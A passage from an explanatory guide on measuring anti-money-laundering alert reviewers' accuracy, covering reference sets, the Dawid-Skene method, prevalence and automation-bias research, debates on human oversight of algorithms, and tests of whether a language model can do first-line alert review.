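Reportable cases are hard to collect. A random sample of the review band would need about 1,430 alerts to yield 100 of them. Using past SARs is much easier, but first reviewers escalated nearly all of those cases. The set would therefore leave out the kinds of laundering that reviewers tend to close, which would make every reviewer's sensitivity look too high.

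#### Adjudication

A bank can save its experts' time by having two reviewers judge each case and sending only the disagreements to a senior investigator. If two reviewers with the usual error rates judged all 2,500 alerts in the invented review band, they would disagree on about 277. If the investigator settled those correctly, about 13 errors would remain: about 7 reportable cases that both reviewers had closed and 6 innocent ones that both had escalated.

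That low number holds only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. To check for shared mistakes, the investigator should also read a random sample of the alerts on which the reviewers agreed. Among 300 jointly closed alerts, there should be about one reportable case. Finding six would suggest that the reviewers share a blind spot.

The investigator should read the file before seeing the reviewers' reasons, and should not know who made which decision. Some cases will still be doubtful. The bank can mark these as unresolved and leave them out of individual scores, but it should report how many there are. It should not drop every disputed case, because the 277 disagreements include about 56 of the band's 175 reportable cases, and the remaining cases would be too easy.

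### Estimating error rates without a sure answer

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each reviewer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was medical: five anaesthetists graded the fitness of 45 patients for a general anaesthetic. The method treats the true answer as a hidden fact about each case and works it out together with the error rates:

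1. Start with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as true and calculate the prevalence and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each case is reportable.
4. Recalculate the rates using the probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule, starting from the odds given by the prevalence. Each reviewer's escalation multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and each reviewer's closure multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. With the usual error rates, these factors are 16 for an escalation and 0.21 for a closure. These are the results for three such reviewers in the review band.

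| Reviewers who escalated | Probability that the case is reportable |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| One of three | 5% |
| Two of three | 80% |
| All three | 99.7% |

The method gives more weight to better reviewers. If the only reviewer to escalate the case had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-escalation rate of 1%, the probability would be 23% instead of 5%. A majority vote would close the case either way.

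For yes-or-no decisions, the method generally needs at least three reviewers. With two, the table of their decisions provides only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each reviewer. With three, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. The bank also has to assume that most reviewers do better than guessing, because the data would fit equally well if every answer the method infers were reversed.

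Shared mistakes are a more serious weakness. If two of the three reviewers accept forged invoices and the third doesn't, the method may count the third reviewer's escalations as false alarms. Including some cases that experts have already settled, and holding the experts' answers fixed, reduces this risk.

Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, proposed combining several unreliable diagnoses to get a more reliable one. A majority vote of three independent reviewers with the usual error rates would catch 90% of reportable cases and escalate only 0.7% of innocent ones. This would still be too expensive for everyday alerts, because the expected cost of reviews and mistakes in the review band would be about $189 per alert, against $139 with a single reviewer. Three reviews make more sense for building a reference set, because the bank uses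 it many times.

### Poor reviewers or a vague rule

Published studies of professional reviewers show how low agreement can be, and they disagree about the cause.

In 2000, Ellen Voorhees of the US standards institute NIST reported on a test collection in which three people judged whether the same documents were relevant to a search topic. When at least one member of a pair marked a document relevant, both did so 42 to 49% of the time, depending on the pair. All three marked 30% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. The pairwise overlap is equivalent to a specific agreement, the measure used above, of roughly 59 to 66%. The judges were research assessors, not lawyers, but writers on legal document review often cite the study.

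Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot tested actual legal work in 2010. They gave two new teams 5,000 documents from a review that Verizon had carried out for the US Justice Department when buying the telephone company MCI. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Pair | Same decision | Agreement on relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| New team A and new team B | 70% | 44% |
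| Original review and team A | 76% | 28% |
| Original review and team B | 72% | 27% |

The two new teams had the lowest raw agreement of any pair, but they agreed most often on which documents were relevant. The lawyers who did the original review had marked only about 10% of the sample relevant, compared with 24% and 29% for the new teams, so their many "not relevant" decisions raised their raw agreement with both teams. The difference also suggests that the original lawyers understood the request differently, perhaps because they knew more about the case.

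Research on drug side effects provides stronger evidence that the rule can be at fault. In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge whether a drug had caused the reaction in each of 63 cases. With only the conventional definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful", pairs of raters agreed on 38 to 63% of cases, and kappa was between 0.21 and 0.40. Six weeks later, the same people judged the same cases in shuffled order, using a questionnaire that gave points for specific facts. Agreement rose to 83 to 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86. Given the delay and the new order, memory is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The study doesn't show that the new answers were right, since the questionnaire could lead raters to the same mistakes.

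Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack re-examined disputed documents from a research exercise on legal review. They attributed most of the disagreements to human error and found few documents that were truly arguable. A clearer rule would do little to prevent errors such as overlooking a paragraph.

A bank can use its reference set to find the source of reviewers' errors. If ten reviewers make 60 wrong closures between them, and 36 of those involve family gifts and are spread evenly across the team, the guide probably needs a better rule on gifts. If one reviewer made 25 of the 60, across all kinds of cases, the problem lies with that reviewer. If the experts who decided the reference answers could not agree on the gift cases, it would be unfair to count those cases against anyone.

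There appears to be no published study of how often money-laundering analysts agree on the same alerts, so a bank has no industry figure to compare its reviewers with and will have to produce its own. *The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) examined a related subject, bias and overconfidence in experts' probability judgments. FinTech Global's *Hawk’s AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews* reports that a vendor's software recommended closing 98% of the alerts that analysts at the payments company Alviere had ruled false. The test treated the analysts' earlier decisions as correct, so if an analyst had wrongly closed an alert and the software recommended closing it too, that counted as a success.

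### Reviewers' decisions as training labels

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the model if the bank trains it on their decisions. In the invented review band, first reviewers escalate about 256 alerts, of which 140 are reportable. If a developer used every escalation as a positive example, about 45% of those examples would not be reportable. As with calibration, investigators' final decisions are better labels, though they still omit the 35 reportable cases that first reviewers closed.

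The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If reviewers miss one reportable case in five at random, the model's scores will be wrong, but with enough data it can still rank cases in roughly the right order, and the bank can recalibrate the scores. If reviewers always close cases with forged invoices, the model learns to give cases with invoices lower scores. Once those scores fall below the lower cut-off, nobody reviews the cases, so no new decision can correct the mistake.

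The same labels distort any comparison between models. Suppose one model picks out exactly the 175 reportable cases in the review band, and another picks out only the 140 that reviewers escalated. Measured against the bank's records, the first has 35 false alarms and a precision of 80%, while the second looks perfect. The bank would therefore choose the second model, even though it misses 35 reportable cases.

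If the bank keeps the reference set out of the training data, it can test both models on answers that do not come from the reviewers alone. Where several people have judged a case, the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method are better for training than yes-or-no labels. A case with an 80% probability can count as 0.8 of a positive example. The bank should also record who made each decision, so that it can correct or remove the labels if it later finds that a reviewer misunderstood the rule.

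### A qualification rule

The invented bank could use the following rule to decide who may review alerts alone. The pass marks are suggestions that fit its invented costs.

1. Two investigators independently judge the candidate cases for the reference set. If they agree on fewer than 80% of escalations, the bank rewrites the guide before it tests anyone.
2. Each reviewer judges 100 reportable and 200 innocent alerts, mixed into the ordinary queue with the scores hidden.
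3. A reviewer qualifies by escalating at least 75 of the reportable alerts and no more than 15 of the innocent ones.
4. Someone who narrowly fails, with 70 to 74 correct escalations or 16 to 20 false ones, gets a second set, and the bank combines the results.
5. If more than half the team gets a type of case wrong, the bank removes it from everyone's score and clarifies the guide.
6. Each month two reviewers judge a random sample of live alerts. The bank reports kappa and their agreement on escalations and closures, and looks into any sharp fall, but nobody passes or fails on these figures.
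7. Everyone takes the test again each year with new cases, and sooner if the guide changes, since fatigue and drift can wear down a reviewer who once qualified.

The two pass marks prevent a reviewer from qualifying by escalating nearly everything or nearly nothing. In the review band, a one-point loss of sensitivity costs the bank $3.50 per alert and a one-point loss of specificity costs $3.72, so the two kinds of error matter about equally.

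A reviewer with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 95% would have about an 87% chance of passing at the first attempt. One with a sensitivity of 65% would have about a 2% chance of reaching 75 correct escalations. The frightened reviewers from the earlier example, who catch 90% of reportable cases but escalate 20% of non-reportable ones, would almost always fail on the second mark.

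At 20 minutes per alert, the test takes each reviewer 100 hours, or about 17 hours a month if the bank spreads it over half a year. A set half the size, with a pass mark of 38 out of 50 for reportable cases, would save each reviewer 50 hours. But about 19% of reviewers with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail on that mark alone, compared with 9% for the full set, and about 7% of those with a true sensitivity of 65% would reach it.

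## How reviewers perform when most alerts are false

The invented bank's cost calculations assume that a first reviewer catches 80% of reportable cases whatever else is in her queue. Psychologists have good reason to doubt this, because people who search for rare things become slower to say they have found one, and their attention can drift. They may also start to copy the software's judgements. No published experiment appears to have tested any of this with people who review money-laundering alerts, so the evidence comes from people who screen luggage, sort suspicious emails or check card payments.

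### Rare cases and the prevalence effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, searchers' ability to tell them from other items hardly changed, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in the evidence they demanded was very large (1.8 standard deviations), though smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

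A reviewer can therefore miss more cases without getting worse at reading files. Suppose the invented bank's reviewer becomes stricter, and her false-escalation rate falls from 5% to 2%. If the evidence in reportable and non-reportable cases follows normal distributions, her sensitivity falls from 80% to about 67%. Over the 2,500 alerts in the review band, reviewers this strict would make about 70 fewer false escalations but miss 23 more reportable cases, leaving the bank about $88,000 a month worse off. The bank loses money because a missed case costs 12.5 times as much as a false escalation. If both errors cost the same, becoming stricter when cases are rare would make sense.

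This also affects how the bank tests its reviewers. A third of the alerts in its qualification test are reportable. If a reviewer took the test in one block, she would soon notice the high share and might escalate more readily than she does in daily work. Spreading the test over six months of ordinary alerts raises the share of reportable cases in her queue only from 7% to about 11%.

The effect may not be as strong in alert review, mainly because reviewers get less feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A bank reviewer who closes an alert usually learns nothing more about it, so laboratory results may overstate the shift in alert review.

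Reviewers could also become more likely to escalate borderline alerts when true ones are rare. When people sort items into categories without feedback, and one category becomes rare, they sometimes start to put more borderline items into it. Reviewing an alert resembles sorting more than searching, and reviewers who fear blame already have a reason to escalate. A bank can't tell from the psychological research alone whether its reviewers have started to escalate more or less.

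### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that long runs of false alarms wear down people's attention or lead them to dismiss alerts without a proper look. At 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours a day, a first reviewer handles 18 alerts. With 7% of alerts reportable, she sees no reportable alerts on about 27% of days. If the bank lowered the cut-off to 1%, that share would rise to 58%.

The closest recent evidence on attention is an experiment by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If that holds for alert review, asking reviewers to be less strict would not help much, because they would still not be taking in the file.

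Distrust is a different problem from inattention. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. A reviewer who has closed 200 false alerts from one rule will probably expect the next one to be false too, and she will usually be right. Telling her to concentrate harder won't make the rule more accurate, so the bank should check each rule's precision and rewrite or retire the worst ones.

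### Automation bias

The best recent test of automation bias (over-reliance on a machine's answer) among professionals is Microsoft's randomized trial of its own AI agent, which sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each 25 real emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group saw neither. Another group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing an agent was involved.

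The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue by giving one malicious email a "harmless" verdict and one harmless email a "malicious" verdict, each with plausible reasons. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "harmless" about 95%.

| Agent's verdict | Right answers, verdict shown | Right answers, control group |
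|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared, against 17% in the control group, but they did better on emails the agent had correctly cleared. The differences in the two "malicious" rows could be due to chance.

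Some of the 29-point gap may come from the prevalence effect rather than the agent's verdict. The agent had put the emails it considered malicious first, so analysts who saw its verdicts met the wrongly cleared threat among 19 harmless emails, while the control group saw the emails in random order. Each analyst judged only one wrongly cleared threat, so the gap is uncertain by about 17 points either way.

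Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it anyway. Skipping these emails would save a lot of work, and it produced most of the trial's gain of up to 6.5 times as many threats found per minute. But analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, and those who saw no verdict caught 83%. Analysts would catch none of these threats if software closed the emails unseen. Where a missed case would do serious harm, these results support hiding the verdict from analysts.

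In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with fraud analysts, who reviewed real transactions in three stages: the data alone, the data with a model score, and the data with the score and an explanation of it. Analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. The score made them faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Half of the sampled transactions were fraudulent, far more than in a real queue.

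*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), a later experiment with three fraud analysts, did not show the same harm, as the analysts caught a similar share of frauds with and without the score. Three people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that showing a score always makes reviewers worse.

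### When reviewers overrule a faulty score

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were misled by errors much less than Bono's analysts were. They decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

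De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Among cases displayed at 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. The tool labelled its highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66% of all cases with that label but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They still took the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that truly belonged in the top group, up from 58%.

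Most of the scoring errors were mild, and even the corrected score only estimates risk. The staff most likely succeeded because they had better information than the tool. They heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even where the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. In Bono's trial, by contrast, the agent's false reasons fitted the email and did not obviously contradict it.

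A bank's reviewers are in a similar position to the county's staff if they can see the customer's full history and have time to read it. They can then notice, for example, that the model has counted a house sale as unexplained income. If they see only the score and the few transactions behind it, they have little information to correct the model with. New staff who have never reviewed a case without a score may also lack the habit of checking, so a bank should train them without scores at first.

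### Do people and software do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also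 know better when to distrust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in an update on generative AI, published in *AutoAnalysis*, that covered 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the comparison with the better of the two. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the human checks on their work were small, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

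In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input on the same case. The averages are therefore mainly an argument against showing reviewers a score and hoping they will combine it sensibly with their own judgment. They do not show that a bank should remove its reviewers, because with two cut-offs, people and software mostly decide different cases. The 2026 analysis links this division of labor to better results, though it can't show that the division caused them.

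### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that most of them assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that they cannot. He cites London police officers who believed that a facial-recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. He argues that requiring human oversight can therefore do harm, by reassuring the public about a tool that officials should have fixed or dropped and by shifting blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, not the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

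Green also objects to treating frequent disagreement with an algorithm as proof of real oversight. US judges often override risk scores, but many do so to detain people the score would have released. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that it improves decisions and that people can oversee it. The public would then review and approve the agency's case.

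Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the evidence on oversight is mixed and that it can work under four conditions. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the case, be in a state to pay attention and act, and want to reduce the risk. A bank's reviewer could fail any of these conditions. She may need a manager's permission to escalate, lack access to account history, be on her eighteenth alert of the day, or earn a bonus for closing files quickly.

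Other defenders of oversight rely on more than the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example in which a manager judges individual applicants, technicians monitor the system's overall performance, and compliance officers investigate complaints of unfairness. A bank could divide the work similarly, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice that the model has become less accurate for a group of customers.

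Green's argument applies fully to a bank that lists its reviewers as a safeguard but has never measured how many cases they miss. It is weaker against a bank that knows its reviewers' error rates and sets its cut-offs accordingly. Green himself concedes that the Allegheny staff corrected many errors. His demand for evidence before adoption is also sensible for a bank, even though the public doesn't vote on its monitoring model.

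### Arranging the queue

#### Hiding the score

Software can use the score to route an alert without showing the score to the reviewer. She records a decision and a short reason, then sees the score and may change her decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies, along with showing a range instead of a single number and requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. If the bank keeps both decisions, it can see how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing the score and whether the changes are for the better.

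The extra time is the main drawback, and the evidence from fraud analysts is mixed, so the bank should test the arrangement on its own staff. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a legal study whose design the bank could use. Participants judged the same kind of court files in separate rooms, and the groups differed only in whether they saw the AI's recommendations and citations on the screen. The bank could run the same comparison with its reference set and measure missed cases, false escalations and time.

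#### Planting known cases

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted cases. X-ray machines add pictures of weapons to the images of passengers' bags, display a message as soon as the screener spots one, and record the screener's results. In the United States, screeners who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T and pointed it out afterwards. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

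A bank would face two obstacles in copying this. The students benefited mainly when the planted target looked like the real one, so planted cash-deposit cases would probably do little to help reviewers detect shell companies. The study also used many planted displays, enough to raise the share of targets from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the invented review band, the bank would have to plant 600 cases a month, which would take 200 extra hours.

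Planting 50 test cases a month is manageable and still gives a useful measurement. If the team catches 40, its sensitivity is probably between 67% and 89%. The cases should come from the reference set and include some that reviewers have wrongly closed before. The software must remove the planted cases before an investigator files a report on a fictitious customer.

#### Mixing score bands

If reviewers work through alerts from highest to lowest score, they know that the last part of the queue contains the fewest reportable cases. Random order avoids this and has no drawback as long as the team finishes the queue. With a backlog, the bank has to put the riskiest alerts first. No experiment seems to have tested random order on its own.

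Planted cases raise the share of reportable alerts that first reviewers see, without exposing more real cases to their mistakes. A more drastic option, sending them the 500 alerts above the upper cut-off, would raise the share from 7% to 11.7%. But the reviewers would wrongly close about 35 of the 175 reportable cases in that group, and the bank would lose about $76,000 a month on the change.

#### Limiting daily volume

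De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on software. That supports a daily limit on alerts per reviewer, but it doesn't establish whether the limit should be 12 or 18. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits had no reliable influence on the prevalence effect, though their tasks took only seconds. Zeimarani and colleagues gave their simulated payment analysts fixed error rates, so their results on shift timing can't show whether tired analysts make worse decisions.

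A bank could test how workload affects the number of cases reviewers miss by randomly giving some reviewers 12 alerts a day and others 18 for a few months, then comparing how many planted cases each group misses. Any limit has to apply to the number of alerts each reviewer handles. U.S. Bank made the mistake of limiting the number of alerts its system raised.

#### Second readers

Laboratory results conflict on whether a second searcher reduces the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening with a second reader.

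For the invented bank, a second reading of every closed alert would cost slightly more than it would save. First reviewers close about 2,244 of the 2,500 alerts in the review band, including 35 that are reportable. Independent second readers would catch 28 of those 35 and avoid $140,000 of harm. Their time would cost about $112,000, and their false escalations would cost another $44,000.

A second reading is worthwhile if it is limited to the riskier closed alerts. When one of the bank's reviewers closes an alert, the odds that it is reportable fall to about a fifth of what they were. The remaining probability is above the 1.74% break-even point only if the original score was above about 7.8%, so the bank should send closed alerts above that score to a second reader. If the two readers tend to make the same mistakes, the second will catch fewer of the first reader's errors, and the threshold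 should be higher.

#### Re-reviewing a random sample

Random re-review finds few missed cases, but it is a good way to learn what kinds reviewers miss. Only about 1.6% of the closed alerts in the review band are reportable, so 300 re-reviews, or 100 hours of work, would uncover four or five. Planted cases give a more precise estimate of the miss rate for the same effort, but someone has to think of them in advance, whereas a random sample can turn up a scheme that nobody at the bank had considered.

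### Signs that review has become a formality

Checking documents will reveal little about how well reviewers perform. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which might cover whether staff have had training or have a stop button, with tests of whether they detect wrong outputs and correctly override them. A bank can run such tests with records it already keeps and a few planted cases.

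*Closing times* are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret. Court staff spend about four minutes on a default judgment, and Bono's analysts seem to have spent about two on an email, so no single minimum suits every kind of review. A bank can work out how long it takes to open and read the records its guide requires, and look into closures that took less. Logs of whether the reviewer opened the account history are better evidence, because a file can sit open while she does something else. Spending the same time on simple and complicated files is also a bad sign.

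Override rates can mislead in both directions. Competent first reviewers close about 90% of the alerts in the invented review band, so a high closing rate is normal there. A reviewer who escalated a random 10% of alerts would have the same closing rate but catch only 10% of the reportable cases. The override rate is more informative where software recommends a decision. If reviewers accept nearly every recommendation to close, the bank should have someone review a random sample of those alerts again without seeing the recommendation.

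*Misses on planted cases* are the most direct evidence. The invented bank needs about seven first reviewers for the band, so 50 planted cases a month are about seven each. That is too few to judge one person monthly, because a reviewer who catches 80% of such cases in the long run would catch four or fewer of the seven in about 15% of months. The bank can judge the team monthly and individuals after about six months.

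If reviewers see the score before they decide, the bank can also use planted cases to test whether they are just following it. For example, it could display a score of 6% on a random half of 100 reportable cases and 18% on the rest. The two halves are equally strong on average, so reviewers who read the files should catch about the same share of each. If they catch 85% of the cases marked 18% and only 60% of those marked 6%, the displayed score is changing their decisions, and the bank should hide it until they have decided.

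## Deciding whether a language model may do the first review

A language model can now attempt the first reviewer's whole job. When the scoring model flags the café owner, the language model retrieves his account history, compares the deposits with earlier summers, closes or escalates the alert, and records the reason. People see only the alerts it escalates. Bretton AI, a company that sells such systems, quotes a client as saying that its alerts have already been reviewed by the time staff check the queue in the morning.

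The cut-off formulas still apply, but with the language model's cost and error rates. The language model in this table is invented and is a little stricter than the bank's reviewers.

| First reviewer | Cost per review | Sensitivity | False-escalation rate | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's reviewers | $50 | 80% | 5% | 1.74% | 24% |
| Language model | $1 | 70% | 2% | 0.26% | 21% |

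The $1 is meant to cover both retrieving records and the model. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, Google and Microsoft already sell models that make compliance decisions for a fraction of a cent.

Cheap review reduces the lower cut-off so much that the bank could start by using the language model on the 7,000 cases between 1% and 5%. Nobody opens these cases now, so the bank misses the 105 that are reportable. The language model would find about 74 of them and wrongly escalate about 138 other cases. The bank would be about $305,000 a month better off if it had enough investigators for the extra files, and it would gain as long as the false-escalation rate for these cases stayed below about 13%.

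It is riskier to let the language model close alerts that a person would otherwise review. SR 26-2, the US guidance on testing models, does not help here because it excludes generative AI.

### Results on alert investigations

In December 2026 Bretton AI released L1 AML Bench, a test of 14 leading language models on 79 first-line alert investigations. To pass a case, a model had to choose correctly between closing and escalating the alert, and write an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny (Randall, 2026, *Can AI spot AML red flags?*). Gemini 4 Argon passed the most cases (43%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%). With only 79 cases, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the order of the top five is unreliable.

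Across all the models, decisions matched those of human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. More than half of the matching decisions fell short of that standard. On cases with ten or more counterparties (the people or firms on the other side of the transactions), the average pass rate was 13%. All the models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases, so even a bank that could pick the best model for each case would have passed at most 55.

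For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgment made up at least 70% of the wrong decisions. The models often identified the warning signs but still reached the wrong conclusion, so better access to data would not fix most of these failures. Eight of the models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity, which is the more expensive error for a bank that loses 12.5 times as much from a missed case as from a false escalation.

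The 65% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases the analysts had escalated. If they and the models each escalated half, 65% agreement gives a kappa of 0.30. If the analysts had closed 80% of the cases, a model that closed everything would have matched them 80% of the time. Randall also doesn't explain how Bretton established the human answers. If each answer was one analyst's decision, some of the mismatches are the analyst's mistakes. If a panel of experts settled the answers, the 65% is stronger evidence that the models were wrong.

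Bretton also has a commercial interest in the result, since low scores for general-purpose models make a specialized product look necessary. Cove Labs, whose business is evaluating AI models, has a commercial interest too, and it reached a similar finding in May. *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports that Cove Labs tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts.

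The research paper *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion. It says language models can give practical support to people who sort alerts when the models have to cite evidence for every claim and list contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. But its results come from synthetic data, so they are weak evidence of how many real cases such a system would miss.

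### An easier task: matching names on sanctions lists

Language models have done much better at sanctions screening. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, September 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compared them with "fuzzy matching", the usual software, which measures how similar two spellings are. The paper tested four larger models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Nova Pro) and a smaller model from each family.

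The test had 2,756 pairs of organization names or street addresses. Half were true matches, and many were deliberately difficult. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." Compared with the best fuzzy method, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms and found 11% more true matches on average. The smaller models raised 80% fewer false alarms and also found 11% more true matches.

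These results do not carry over to alert review, where a reviewer has to judge whether a customer's explanation is believable. They may not fully carry over even to real sanctions screening. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the difficult variations, though people checked them. The pairs came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet and included no individuals' names. True matches are also far rarer in practice. At the median rate in the 2018 survey of US banks, one in 2.5 million, removing 92% of false alarms would still leave about 200,000 false alarms for each true match.

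Allen and Hatfield also tried a two-cut-off scheme with the language model in place of the reviewer. Fuzzy matching ruled out pairs scoring below 45 out of 100 and accepted those above 98, and the language model decided the rest. This reduced the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. They chose the cut-offs based on how scores related to outcomes in their own data, so a bank would need to check them on new pairs.

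### The model that closes everything

Suppose a language model closes all 3,000 alerts in the invented month. It is correct on about 88% of them, because 2,650 are false alarms, but it misses all 350 reportable cases. Its kappa with the correct answers is zero, while its AC1, a coefficient that some statisticians prefer to kappa, is 0.87. It would score 100% on a test that counted only how many false alarms it closed.

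The same fault may not show in vendors' figures. Bretton AI reports that one client's escalations to enhanced review fell by about 95%. A model that closed every case would cut escalations by 100%, so the drop is an improvement only if the number of reportable cases escalated did not also fall.

A bank should therefore begin by measuring the language model's sensitivity and false-escalation rate separately on the reference set, as it would for a new reviewer. The hypothetical language model would probably fail the bank's qualification test, because with a true sensitivity of 70% it has about a 16% chance of escalating at least the required 75 of 100 reportable alerts. The set should include cases that arose after the model was trained, because older published cases may have been in its training data. It should also include enough complex cases to measure the model's performance on them separately.

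### Comparing the language model with the reviewers it would replace

The next check compares the kappa between the language model and a person with the kappa between two people on the same alerts. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that software for grading financial documents agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. These are raw percentages, so they don't correct for agreement by chance.

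The language model misses 105 of the invented bank's 350 reportable cases, while a reviewer misses 70. Across all 3,000 alerts, the model's expected kappa with a reviewer is 0.50, compared with 0.49 between two reviewers. Judged by kappa alone, the model would look at least as good as a second reviewer, because its lower rate of false escalations offsets its extra misses.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that no accepted value of kappa or accuracy settles whether a language model can replace people. Their test is designed to give a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 cases, and works like this:

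1. Set one reviewer aside.
2. For each case, see whether the language model or that reviewer agrees with more of the remaining reviewers. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the language model does at least nearly as well as the reviewer. When the reviewers are experts, the test allows it to fall short by up to 20 percentage points, because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests.
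5. The language model passes if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement where mistakes are serious.

In the experiments, at least one language model passed on nine of ten datasets, though results varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on color but did poorly on shape.

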